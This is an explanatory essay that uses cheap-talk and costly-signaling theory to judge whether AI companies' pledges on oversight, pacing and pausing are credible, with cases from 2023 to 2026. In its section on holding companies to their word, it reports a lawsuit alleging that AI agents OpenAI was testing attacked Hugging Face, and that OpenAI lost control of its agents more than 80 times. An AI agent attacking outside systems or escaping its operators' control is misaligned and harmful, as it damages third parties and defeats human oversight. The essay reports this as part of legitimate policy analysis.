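# Judging whether AI companies' statements on oversight are credible commitments or cheap talk

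## What AI companies have said about oversight, and what there is to judge

Companies that build advanced AI systems have asked governments to license and inspect them, promised to test their models before release, and published rules for when they would stop building. Many of these promises are voluntary, and a voluntary promise is only as good as the company's reasons for keeping it when that would mean losing money or a lead over a rival. Economists and political scientists call a promise a credible commitment if the speaker will still have reason to keep it when the time comes. They contrast it with cheap talk, a message that the speaker gives up nothing to send, that binds no one, and that nobody can check. Both ideas apply to oversight statements, which here means any public statements by an AI company about outside checks on its work, whether the company is making a promise or asking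 others to act.

Most of the statements that matter come from five companies. OpenAI, under its chief executive Sam Altman, makes ChatGPT. Anthropic, under Dario Amodei, makes Claude and listed on the stock market in November 2026. Google DeepMind, which Demis Hassabis co-founded, is Google's AI laboratory, and Google usually signs on its behalf. Meta owns Facebook and Instagram. Elon Musk's xAI now goes by SpaceXAI, though the press still used both names in September 2026. All five build frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of their day.

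### Four kinds of statement

It helps to sort the statements before judging them, because a company can only break some of them.

Advocacy asks governments or rivals to act. It promises nothing about the speaker's own conduct, so people can disagree with it or suspect its motives, but they cannot catch the speaker breaking it. In May 2023 Altman recommended to a Senate subcommittee an agency that would license the most capable AI projects and could revoke those licences, according to Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*. The same month OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which Altman wrote with two of his co-founders, proposed an international authority, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. The essay does not commit OpenAI to any of this. It says only that companies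 "could" begin by adopting parts of the scheme before any law requires it. It also opposes requiring licences or audits for models below a high threshold of capability, and it places the systems of 2023 below that threshold.

In a pledge, by contrast, a company says what it will or will not do itself. Some pledges are unilateral. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to accept embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to the company. They would check whether Anthropic follows its own safety practices and report incidents. He called on governments to require the same of other companies, but Anthropic's promise does not depend on their doing so.

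Companies have also made joint pledges. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including all five above, agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to publish a safety framework, a policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it does when a model shows them. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds. The companies set those thresholds themselves, with input from governments and others, and can change their approach later if they explain why. Although they signed together, the text has no clause releasing one company if another defaults, so no company's promise depends on what the others do.

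Conditional pledges take effect or lapse depending on what rivals or governments do. One example is the second step of Amodei's plan, in which frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common limits to pace AI development. Pacing means deliberately slowing the rate at which AI capabilities improve, without stopping. Anthropic cannot carry out this step alone, and Amodei thinks parts of it need government support to be legal.

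Sorting the statements like this changes how some famous ones look. On 12 September 2026, within nine hours of Amodei's essay, the heads of three rival laboratories had endorsed it. Musk wrote that "Dario is right", Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and Hassabis called the direction correct. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, concluded that industry moguls had "vowed to limit themselves". That is too generous. In the words Berkowitz quotes, only Amodei offered outsiders any new access. The other three endorsed an idea. (Altman did also say that OpenAI would put off its stock-market listing to concentrate on safety work. That is a real decision about the company's conduct, but it opens nothing to inspection.)

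More advocacy followed within days. OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would require frontier companies to embed outside evaluators, and Musk called for AI companies, including Chinese ones, to test one another's models. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports both. OpenAI's support for the bill does not commit it to letting evaluators in if the bill fails.

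### The record since 2023

- May 2023: Altman asks the Senate for a licensing agency, and OpenAI calls for an international inspectorate.
- 21 July 2023: Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta but not xAI, accept the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) on testing, security and disclosure.
- September 2023: Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy, by Anthropic's own account the first safety framework of any company.
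- 21 May 2024: Sixteen companies sign the Seoul commitments and agree to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France.
- February 2025: The French summit meets in Paris, and Anthropic uses the occasion to ask governments to enforce the transparency of these frameworks.
- July 2026: Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, find that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped promises to pause near danger thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*.
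- 12 September 2026: Amodei calls for pacing, and Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorse him.
- 29 September 2026: The same five companies and the chipmaker Nvidia sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, as Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).
- 30 November 2026: Amodei publishes a second pacing essay and reveals a delay in training Anthropic's next model, as Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026).

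The promises grew more demanding until 2024 and then softened. In 2023 the companies agreed to test models before releasing them. At Seoul they agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not make it safe enough. Two years later, when their models were far more powerful, four of the five had retreated from promises to pause. The Future of Life Institute has long pressed for stricter action, so its verdicts deserve some skepticism, but anyone can check them by comparing the old policies with the new ones. If a company softens a promise as the time to keep it approaches, the promise did little to constrain the company, even if the company meant it.

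### Sincere, credible, adequate

People who argue about these statements are often answering different questions. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, responded to the September essay by daring Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they refused, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an industry's attempt to bend regulation to its own advantage. Sacks was asking whether the speakers were sincere, but a refusal would not show that they weren't. A chief executive who badly wants the whole industry to slow down may still refuse to do so alone, because he expects to lose his lead and change nothing.

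Miranda Bogen, of the Center for Democracy and Technology, had another worry. She told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can find faults but "can't change companies' behavior" without other tools, such as a duty to fix what the testers find. She questions whether it would be enough for every company to let the evaluators in and keep its word.

Neither of them was asking about credibility, which is whether Anthropic will let the evaluators in and let them stay after an embarrassing report.

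A promise can pass any one of these three tests and fail the other two. For example, Anthropic promised on 30 November 2026 that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model in research aimed at making future models more capable. The waiting period is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems.

Amodei could mean every word of this promise, and Anthropic could still end the arrangement some months later if a rival pulled ahead. That would not make him a liar, since he described the arrangement as an experiment. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes on AI risk, doubts that even keeping the promise would achieve much. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the inadequacy of 14 days nearly beyond words.

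Anthropic may have made the promise to please investors and quiet critics. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the company's shares jumped on the news of the delay, at a time of mounting criticism from AI safety advocates who had once been its closest allies. This proves nothing about motive, since investors can welcome a sincere promise too. An insincere promise would still be too small, but Anthropic might well keep it, because two weeks per model is not long for a company that has just put off its next model by six weeks. Amodei called that six-week delay "very substantial" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*).

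A promise to wait can be adequate without having the other two qualities if the wait is long enough. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, which Parekh (2026), in *AI*, compares with the 14 days Anthropic has adopted for itself. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, and probably an international agreement. Anthropic could promise, without intending to follow through, to wait for as many years as safety required, whatever anyone else did. If Lifland is right about the time needed, that promise might be adequate, at least for Anthropic's own models. But nobody should believe it, because every month of waiting would give the company a stronger reason to stop waiting.

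The more good a promise would do, the more a company usually has to give up to keep it, and so the harder it is to believe. A company can look reliable by promising very little. A company whose promises are credible may therefore still be unsafe, and it may keep a pledge that critics call weak.

Public evidence can do more to settle the question of credibility than those of sincerity or adequacy. Whether a company will keep its promise depends mostly on things outsiders can examine, such as the promise's wording, the penalties for breaking it, the behaviour of competitors and the company's past conduct. Sincerity depends on what executives privately intend, and a company's intentions can change when its executives do. Adequacy depends on how dangerous the next models will be and how quickly researchers can learn to control them. Amodei and Lifland both take the danger seriously but disagree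 widely on these points.

### Why outsiders cannot wait and see

Waiting to see whether a company keeps its promises takes too long for the people with the most at stake.

Whether a government believes AI companies' promises can affect whether it legislates. When the Biden administration announced the July 2023 commitments, it was drafting an executive order and planning to pursue legislation, so it treated the promises as a step towards rules. In September 2026 the Trump administration took nearly the opposite approach. Trump called the new accord morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The agreement created no new legal requirements, though its text leaves room for laws later. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Sacks presented the accord as companies "accepting responsibility" for safety,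 while Amodei, who had signed it, called it only "a start". If the companies keep their word, the government will have avoided a law it may not have needed, but if they break it, the government may find out from an accident, with no law in place. A government that distrusts a sound promise can also do harm, because it may write clumsy rules to replace something that was already working.

A rival faces the same problem and has less time to decide. OpenAI can hold its new models back from research if it believes that Anthropic will do the same. If that belief is wrong, OpenAI falls behind and may not catch up. If OpenAI wrongly doubts Anthropic, both companies race when both would have preferred not to. OpenAI has to choose without being able to see the relevant work inside Anthropic. Amodei presents embedded evaluators as the key step for verifying any pacing promise, which is a fair point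 in their favour, but a rival must still decide how far to trust an arrangement that Anthropic set up for itself.

The most important promises will take the longest to test. The Seoul promise to abandon a model applies only once a company has a model that it cannot make safe enough, and by then a legislature that relied on the promise will have lost years. The 14-day wait will be tested sooner, but Anthropic has moved the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage of building one, from November to January. Amodei is asking Congress for rules now, so Congress may well have to respond before anyone has seen Anthropic complete a 14-day wait.

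Outsiders therefore have to judge a promise before the time comes to keep it, and they can use four tests. The first is specificity, or whether the promise is precise enough for an outsider to tell, on a given date, if the company has broken it. The second is enforceability, which depends on who could penalize the company for breaking the promise and whether the penalty would outweigh the gain. The third is conditionality, meaning what rivals or governments must do before the promise takes effect, and which of their actions would release the company from it. The fourth is track record, or what the company did with its earlier promises once keeping them went against its interests.

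## Cheap talk: when words that cost nothing still inform

Outsiders can sometimes take a company's word without applying the four tests, and economists have worked out fairly precisely when.

Farrell and Rabin's *Cheap Talk* (1996) defines the term as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable messages that may affect the listener's beliefs". Such messages can still be true and useful. How listeners act on them can help or hurt the speaker, so a speaker who would suffer from a listener's mistake has a reason to tell the truth.

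Their example is a job applicant, Sally, and a firm, Rayco, which has one demanding job and one easy one. An able person would be bored in the easy job, and a less able person would be miserable in the demanding one. If Sally wants the job that suits her, she tells Rayco how able she is and Rayco believes her. But suppose the demanding job pays better and Rayco can't easily monitor performance, so Sally wants that job whatever her ability. Talking still costs her nothing, but her interests have changed, so she will claim high ability either way and Rayco will learn nothing from the claim.

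### Babbling, and a regulator who learns nothing

Even when Sally has no reason to lie, it can be rational for Rayco to ignore her. If Rayco ignores whatever she says, she may as well make random noises, and Rayco is then right to ignore them. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium (an equilibrium is a situation in which nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour). Every cheap-talk game has one. Farrell and Rabin think it absurd in Sally's first case, because people who share a language start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. But if every kind of speaker has the same reason to say the same thing, asking why doesn't help the listener tell them apart, and babbling is the only outcome left.

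A regulator of AI companies could easily end up there. Say the regulator thinks it 50% likely that a company sincerely wants inspection. The company gains 10 if the regulator believes it, perhaps because the regulator then drops a stricter rule, and it gains that 10 whether or not it is sincere. Saying "we welcome inspection" costs nothing, so both a sincere and an insincere company say it. The regulator's new estimate is the probability that a company making the statement is sincere:

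(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.5

The estimate stays at 50%. If only 60% of the insincere companies spoke, it would rise to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.3), or 62.5%. But the quiet ones would gain from speaking and lose nothing, so they would start talking too, and the estimate would fall back to 50%. Wolitzky (2024, *Lecture 4*) gives this as a standard case in which cheap talk conveys nothing, because the speaker wants the same response from the listener whatever the truth is.

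The regulator has not learned that the company is lying, either. Half of the companies that say "we welcome inspection" are sincere, so lowering the estimated chance of sincerity to 20% after hearing it is the same kind of mistake as raising it to 80%.

### How much more a company can say as interests converge

Most real cases lie between Sally's two. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a better-informed sender whose interests partly overlap with the listener's. In the model, the sender in effect reports only a range in which the truth lies, and communication can be more informative when the two sides' preferences are more alike.

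A simple version of the model, from Wolitzky's lecture, can be applied to a regulator. The danger of a new model lies somewhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and only the company knows it. The regulator wants rules exactly as strict as the danger warrants. The company wants them laxer by 0.1, and both sides' losses grow with the square of the distance from what they want. The company can't credibly report an exact figure, because if the regulator believed such figures, the company would understate the danger by 0.1. But it can credibly say whether the danger is above or below 0.7. If it says "below", the regulator sets strictness at 0.35, the middle of that range, and if it says "above", at 0.85. A company whose model has a danger of 0.8 wants strictness of 0.7, which is much closer to 0.85 than to 0.35, so it truthfully says "above". It would prefer to understate the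 danger slightly, but saying "below" would make the rules much laxer than it wants.

If *b* is the gap between what the two sides want, the company can sustain *N* different ranges only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1. A gap of 0.1 allows two ranges, a gap of 0.05 allows three, and a gap of 0.01 allows seven. At 0.25 or more, only babbling is possible.

People do behave roughly like this. In a laboratory test of the theory, *An experimental study of strategic information transmission*, messages became less informative as preferences diverged. *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling* (Backus, Blake and Tadelis, 2019) studied millions of online bargaining interactions. Items that sellers listed at multiples of $100 drew offers 8% to 12% lower but were 15% to 25% more likely to sell. A seller pays nothing to type a round number, but it still informs buyers, because a patient seller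 doesn't want the low offers that come with it. An insincere AI company has no such reason to avoid saying "we welcome inspection".

A company that always wants lighter rules may still provide useful information on some questions. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods who only wants to make a sale. By truthfully saying which good is better, the seller raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, an AI company might credibly tell a regulator whether cyberattacks or biological weapons are the more urgent danger, provided it would object equally to rules on either. That condition is hard to meet, because a company that earns its money from coding tools would probably prefer the regulator to focus on biological weapons.

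### Two questions to ask about a stated intention

Companies mostly talk about what they will do, and they can change their minds. Farrell and Rabin propose two properties to look for in such statements. A message is self-signaling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. It is self-committing if, once the listener believes it, the speaker wants to do as they said. For example, Susan and Roberto want to eat together, and she tells him which restaurant she is going to. Her message is self-signaling because she gains nothing by sending him to the wrong place, and self-committing because once he is on his way there, she wants to go there too.

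"We welcome inspection" isn't self-signaling, because an insincere company wants the regulator to believe it as much as a sincere one does. It also isn't self-committing, because the company collects its gain of 10 when the regulator believes it, before any inspector arrives. An insincere company then still has something to hide and nothing more to gain by letting inspectors in. A sincere company would let them in, but it would have done so without making the statement.

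"We will stop if our rival stops" is harder to judge, because it depends on what the company would do if its rival did stop. If it would rather race on alone, the promise is neither self-committing nor self-signaling. If it would rather stop too, the promise is self-committing but still not self-signaling. Farrell and Rabin explain why with an example from the game theorist Robert Aumann, in which two hunters, Artemis and Calliope, each choose between stag and rabbits. If both hunt stag they get 9 each, and if both hunt rabbits they get 7 each. If only one hunts stag, she gets nothing and the rabbit hunter gets 8. Suppose Artemis says she will hunt stag. If Calliope believes her and hunts stag, Artemis does best to hunt stag too, since she gets 9 instead of 8. But if Artemis secretly plans to hunt rabbits, she still wants Calliope to hunt stag, because she then gets 8 instead of 7, so she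 would say she will hunt stag whatever she plans to do.

Aumann concluded that Calliope should ignore the announcement. Farrell and Rabin take his argument seriously but suspect that talking would help the hunters a good deal in practice. They are probably right about hunters, but an AI company deciding whether to believe its rival has more reason to side with Aumann, because it may never recover from being the only one to stop.

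### Why a sincere company may break its word

In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed that a promise can fail even when the speaker means it and never comes to want anything different. Economists call this time inconsistency. Kydland and Prescott call a policy consistent if the choice made in each period is the best one available then, taking past decisions as given and assuming the policymaker will make later choices the same way. The best overall plan is often not consistent.

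A government that wants to keep houses off a flood plain might announce that it will never build dams there. If people believed this, they would live elsewhere. But they know that the government will want to protect the houses once they are standing, so they build them, and the government builds the dams. The government is neither selfish nor short-sighted, and at each step it does what is best from then on. Its plan fails because people anticipate this and act on it.

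A promise to abandon a model that proves too dangerous has the same structure. Much of the benefit to the company comes before such a model exists, as legislators hold off on regulation and researchers who worry about safety take jobs there. Once the model exists, stopping would mainly hurt the company, and might let a more careless rival take the lead. Executives who care only about safety could honestly conclude that the world is better off if they carry on. Concern for its reputation gives the company some reason to keep its word, but not much if it thinks this model will decide the race.

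In July 2026, senior employees of several leading laboratories signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

A sincere statement is therefore not necessarily credible. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, reaches a similar conclusion about corporate statements of ethical principle. Such a statement can honestly describe what particular people intend and still be useless for predicting what their company will do.

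### The case for listening anyway

Companies' cheap talk still deserves some attention. The argument for this is that it helps companies coordinate, gives employees and journalists a standard to hold a company to, and puts admissions of risk on record that are awkward to deny later. Each of these claims has some merit, though less than its defenders would like.

The premise about coordination has the best support in theory, since cheap talk is good at helping people coordinate. Before 12 September 2026, the head of a laboratory who privately wanted to slow down could not be sure that the others would even say they wanted to. After the endorsements of Amodei's essay, which Berkowitz described as setting aside years of feuds, each had the others' public word. But ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) raises the objection that putting the agreement into practice is harder.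 Farrell and Rabin discuss a couple who want to spend the evening together, though one prefers the opera and the other a prize fight. If each only announces a favourite, they have not coordinated. Similarly, the laboratories agreed that everyone should go slower, but each presumably prefers the version in which the others slow down most.

On 18 September 2026, paying subscribers to the four companies' chatbots sued them, alleging that the public statements of 12 September were part of an illegal agreement that would make their subscriptions less valuable. Huamani reports that the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own. Their allegation doesn't show that the statements coordinated anything. Still, antitrust law has long discouraged competitors from talking to one another about prices, and Farrell and Rabin think this is right because nobody can be confident that such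 talk will fail. The more precisely the companies say who will slow down and by how much, the more useful their statements are for coordination, and the more the companies look like a cartel. Amodei anticipated this problem and asked the government to mediate such discussions "or at least enable" them.

The clearest case so far of holding a company to its statements is California's lawsuit against OpenAI. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* over the attack relies heavily on OpenAI's own words. It alleges that the company assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight, and that it then broke its own internal policies. OpenAI may defeat these allegations, but its assurances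 allowed the state to accuse it of misleading people.

Employees can apply the same pressure. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry in September 2026 and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". According to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, Amodei's essay followed a few days later. It is not known whether Coxon influenced it.

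This premise no longer describes cheap talk, because a company that expects legal penalties or staff departures if it breaks its word is sending what CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls a costly signal. Vague statements, the kind companies make most freely, rarely become costly signals because nobody can say when a company has broken them. The standard may also come into use too late. By California's account, OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face days after it began, so the assurances had not led anyone to catch it in time.

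The premise about admissions rests on the idea that people are believable when they speak against their own interest. In the regulator's example, the company wants lax rules, so the regulator can believe the company when it says the danger is high. Admissions can also be used against a company later. The California complaint notes that OpenAI had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, and it argues that the attack on Hugging Face was therefore "entirely foreseeable".

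But it is not always clear that a warning goes against the company's interest. A company that calls its technology frighteningly powerful may attract investors or, as Sacks suspected, help win rules that burden smaller rivals more. It can also warn about AI in general without admitting anything about the model it is about to release. And if prosecutors start quoting old warnings in court, lawyers at other companies will advise issuing fewer. The most specific admission in the opening pages of the complaint is that OpenAI had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI made that admission to the Attorney General's office, which had subpoenaed the company.

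## Costly signals: what a company gives up to be believed

A regulator may learn something about a company that actually has to let inspectors in, because inspection hurts a company more when it has something to hide. The regulator learns nothing from the statement "we welcome inspection" when any company can make it without giving anything up.

### When a sacrifice separates the sincere from the insincere

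In 1973, the economist Michael Spence explained when a costly act is believable, using schooling as his example. Able students find a degree easier to earn than less able ones do, so employers can learn something about ability from the degree even if the courses taught nothing useful. A signal works only if its cost is less than the benefit of being believed for a sincere sender, but more than that benefit for an insincere one.

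In the earlier example, the regulator thinks the company is 50% likely to be sincere, and the company gains 10 from being believed. If it opened itself to outside evaluators, a sincere company would lose 3, mostly in staff time. An insincere one would lose 12, because the evaluators would find practices that it must then change or explain. A sincere company therefore opens up, for a net gain of 10 − 3 = 7, while an insincere one stays closed because it would lose 2 overall, so the regulator can tell with certainty which kind of company it is dealing with.

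Now raise the gain to 15, perhaps because the rule that the company hopes to avoid has become stricter. The sincere firm gains 12 by opening up, but the insincere firm gains 15 − 12 = 3, so it opens up too. The regulator's estimate falls back to 50%, although neither the firms nor the evaluators have changed. Deeper access could restore the signal. If the evaluators saw twice as much and both costs doubled, to 6 and 24, the sincere firm would gain 9 and the insincere firm would lose 9. (Even when the signal fails, the evaluators are inside an insincere company and may catch it. That is arguably worth more than a signal.)

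The difference between what a signal costs a sincere firm and what it costs an insincere one matters more than the size of either cost. If a firm gains 10 by admitting evaluators, both kinds will admit them at a cost of 8 and neither will at a cost of 11. A large sacrifice that would hurt every company equally is therefore little evidence of which ones are sincere, though people often judge a sacrifice by its size.

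A costly signal is less credible when the gains from breaking the commitment may grow, which is a serious problem in AI. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could reassure other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. One obstacle, which they call the power shift problem, is that a cost that looks prohibitive today may look trivial compared with the gains from powerful AI. An aggressive state could therefore accept the cost, wait until it had the technology, and break its word. They are writing about states, but a company could reason the same way if it expected its next model to win the whole market.

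A sincere company may also have too much to lose by proving its sincerity. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, points out that evidence of good conduct may compromise security, privacy or trade secrets. If a sincere company would lose 11 to gain 10, it will refuse to provide the evidence, and outsiders will learn nothing about its sincerity from the refusal. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, Brundage suggests that neutral auditors could vouch for a company's claims without publishing all the evidence. He also suggests laws requiring companies to share certain information, so that no company takes the commercial risk alone. Such a law would give the regulator the information, but complying with it would not signal a company's sincerity.

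### Four ways to pay

In a 1997 article on foreign policy, the political scientist James Fearon described two ways a government can make a threat or promise believable. It can tie its hands by arranging to lose something later only if it backs down. Or it can sink costs by immediately giving up something it cannot recover, whatever happens later.

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that sunk costs and tied hands differ in two respects. Sunk costs are incurred before the sender decides whether to keep its word, and they are the same either way. The costs of tied hands come after that decision and depend on it. That leaves two combinations that Fearon had not covered. Installment costs fall due in the future whether or not the sender keeps its word. Reducible costs are incurred at once, but the sender can offset them later by keeping its word.

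Quek illustrates sunk and installment costs with an American nuclear base in an allied country. The money spent building the base is a sunk cost, and the money needed to maintain it is an installment cost. Quek's example of a reducible cost is packing your bags before threatening to move out after a quarrel. The packing is wasted effort if you stay, but if you leave, you would have had to do it anyway.

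An AI company could support a promise to admit evaluators in any of four ways. It could tie its hands by announcing the promise to employees who would resign if it broke its word, or by making itself subject to legal penalties. It could sink a cost by paying for a safety institute that it could never sell. It could commit to installments by signing a fixed contract to fund the evaluators for five years. Or it could build secure offices and software that only the evaluators could use, so that it would recover the value of that spending only by letting them in.

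A sender may stop paying installments. Quek observes that it may therefore need to tie its hands as well. A company that moves engineers to safety work "indefinitely" has this problem, because it can move them back.

Quek also tested whether people find a threat more believable when it costs more. In December 2017, 1,707 American adults recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, read that Country X had threatened to go to war unless Country Z withdrew from disputed territory. Quek assigned each of them at random to one kind of cost and one of three amounts, 0, 2 or 10, on a scale where 10 meant extremely costly. They then rated how likely X was to carry out its threat if Z stayed, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). These were the average ratings:

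| Kind of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

High sunk costs made the threat clearly more believable than a threat with no cost (p < 0.001, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large less than once in a thousand tries). High tied-hands costs also helped, but less (p = 0.035). High installment costs did not clearly help, since the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.147). People may discount costs that a sender has not yet incurred. For all three types, a low cost was no better than no cost, which fits Fearon's conjecture that a half-hearted signal may reveal a lack of resolve. Only reducible costs helped whether they were low or high.

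The experiment is weaker evidence about which mechanism works best. A cost of 0 is the same whether it is sunk or reducible, yet ratings for threats with no cost ranged from 3.11 to 4.45, so the wording of the scenarios evidently affected them. The ratings also measure what people believe, and people can be bad at reading signals. In an earlier experiment, a signaling game played for real rewards, Quek found that players with high resolve sank costs more often than others did. Sinking costs was therefore informative about resolve, but opponents were just as likely to back down without that signal as with it.

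### How CSET applied this to AI companies

*Decoding Intentions* (CSET, 2023) applies the four mechanisms to AI. Its examples of tying hands include public commitments to test models. It counts large investments in testing facilities as sunk costs, continuing verification of AI systems as an installment cost, and investment in more interpretable models as a reducible cost.

Some of the examples fit governments better than companies. CSET lists licensing and registration requirements among the sunk costs. A government may reveal something about its intentions by imposing such requirements, but a company reveals nothing about its own by obeying them, because it has no choice.

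One of the report's three case studies examines how companies released large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Anthropic had a version of Claude in 2022 but did not release it until 2023, after OpenAI had launched ChatGPT. CSET interpreted the delay as a costly signal of restraint, the cost being the revenue Anthropic lost over time. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the report, was on OpenAI's board at the time, and Altman complained to her that it criticised OpenAI while praising Anthropic.

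Altman complained mainly about the damage to OpenAI, which doesn't settle whether CSET interpreted the delay correctly. A better reason for doubt is that outsiders learned of Anthropic's motive from Anthropic, after the fact. Another is that a sacrifice shows what a company was willing to lose only if the company knew roughly what it was losing. Nobody knew how much an early chatbot could earn before ChatGPT succeeded, so Anthropic may have given up far more than it realised.

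CSET's case suggests asking, about any apparent sacrifice, what the company knowingly gave up, who else can verify it, and whether it would have happened anyway. Three acts from 2026 differ greatly on these points.

### Anthropic's refusal of unrestricted military use

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025 and kept its prohibitions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans in its terms. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered it to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), which is based on the court's opinion, Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

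Hegseth announced the next day that he was having Anthropic designated a supply-chain risk. The formal determination followed on 3 March, and on 6 March the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The Next Web (2026) reported that contractors had to certify that they did not use Claude in their Pentagon work. Hegseth had threatened a much broader restriction, writing in a post that nobody who did business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic" (quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Casts Cloud of Doubt Over Anthropic’s AI Business*).

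At a minimum, Anthropic gave up the contract. Its finance chief, Krishna Rao, told a federal court that the government's actions could cut the company's 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. That figure deserves caution because Anthropic was asking the court to block the blacklisting and so had reason to stress the harm. Rao also gave the estimate after Anthropic had refused. When it refused, Anthropic probably expected to lose an amount between the value of the contract and Rao's estimate.

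Anthropic's refusal is unusually easy to verify. Hegseth confirmed it, though he had no wish to make the company look principled, and the judges who later ruled against Anthropic described the same sequence of events.

Anthropic could have kept the contract by signing, and a company indifferent to how the military used its models would have had little reason to refuse. Such a company might have hoped to win goodwill among engineers and customers, but it would have risked a great deal of money to do so, with OpenAI, Google and xAI ready to take over the work. Anthropic probably wasn't mainly seeking a public quarrel either, since Amodei apologised for a leaked internal post about the dispute and the company insisted that its only concerns were the two exceptions.

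Anthropic may still recover some of its losses. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one of the government's two designations unlawful, but on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other 2–1 (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). Morse thinks the full court will probably rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). A win would not weaken the signal, because in February Anthropic could not have counted on one.

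So the refusal is good evidence that Anthropic will accept a large loss to keep a limit on how others use Claude. It is much weaker evidence that Anthropic will accept oversight of its own work, because admitting evaluators means accepting some outside authority, and in this dispute Anthropic was resisting one. The refusal leaves open how Anthropic would treat an evaluator whose report threatened its next release.

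### Anthropic's six-week delay

The delay in pretraining Anthropic's next model looks more relevant, since it restricts what the company itself builds. Amodei said Anthropic would use the time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the learned settings a thief would need to copy it. He said no incident had prompted the decision, and Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. He also said the company had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders from the teams that build its models.

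In calendar time, a six-week pretraining delay is a real sacrifice when, as Amodei says, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Anthropic is still doing research during the delay. Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, reports that in his group's model the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this is a slight underestimate. That figure is a better measure of the safety benefit than of lost sales, but it suggests that Anthropic gave up much less of its research lead than "six weeks" implies. The staff transfers may be the larger sacrifice, if they last.

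Outsiders have no good way to check any of this. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining some models and moved on to the later stages of their training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would expose a fake pause. That offers some protection, but more against an outright lie than against describing an ordinary gap in the schedule as a pause. The embedded evaluators Anthropic has begun to work with could compare the January date with the company's earlier plans and publish what they find, if they are free to do so.

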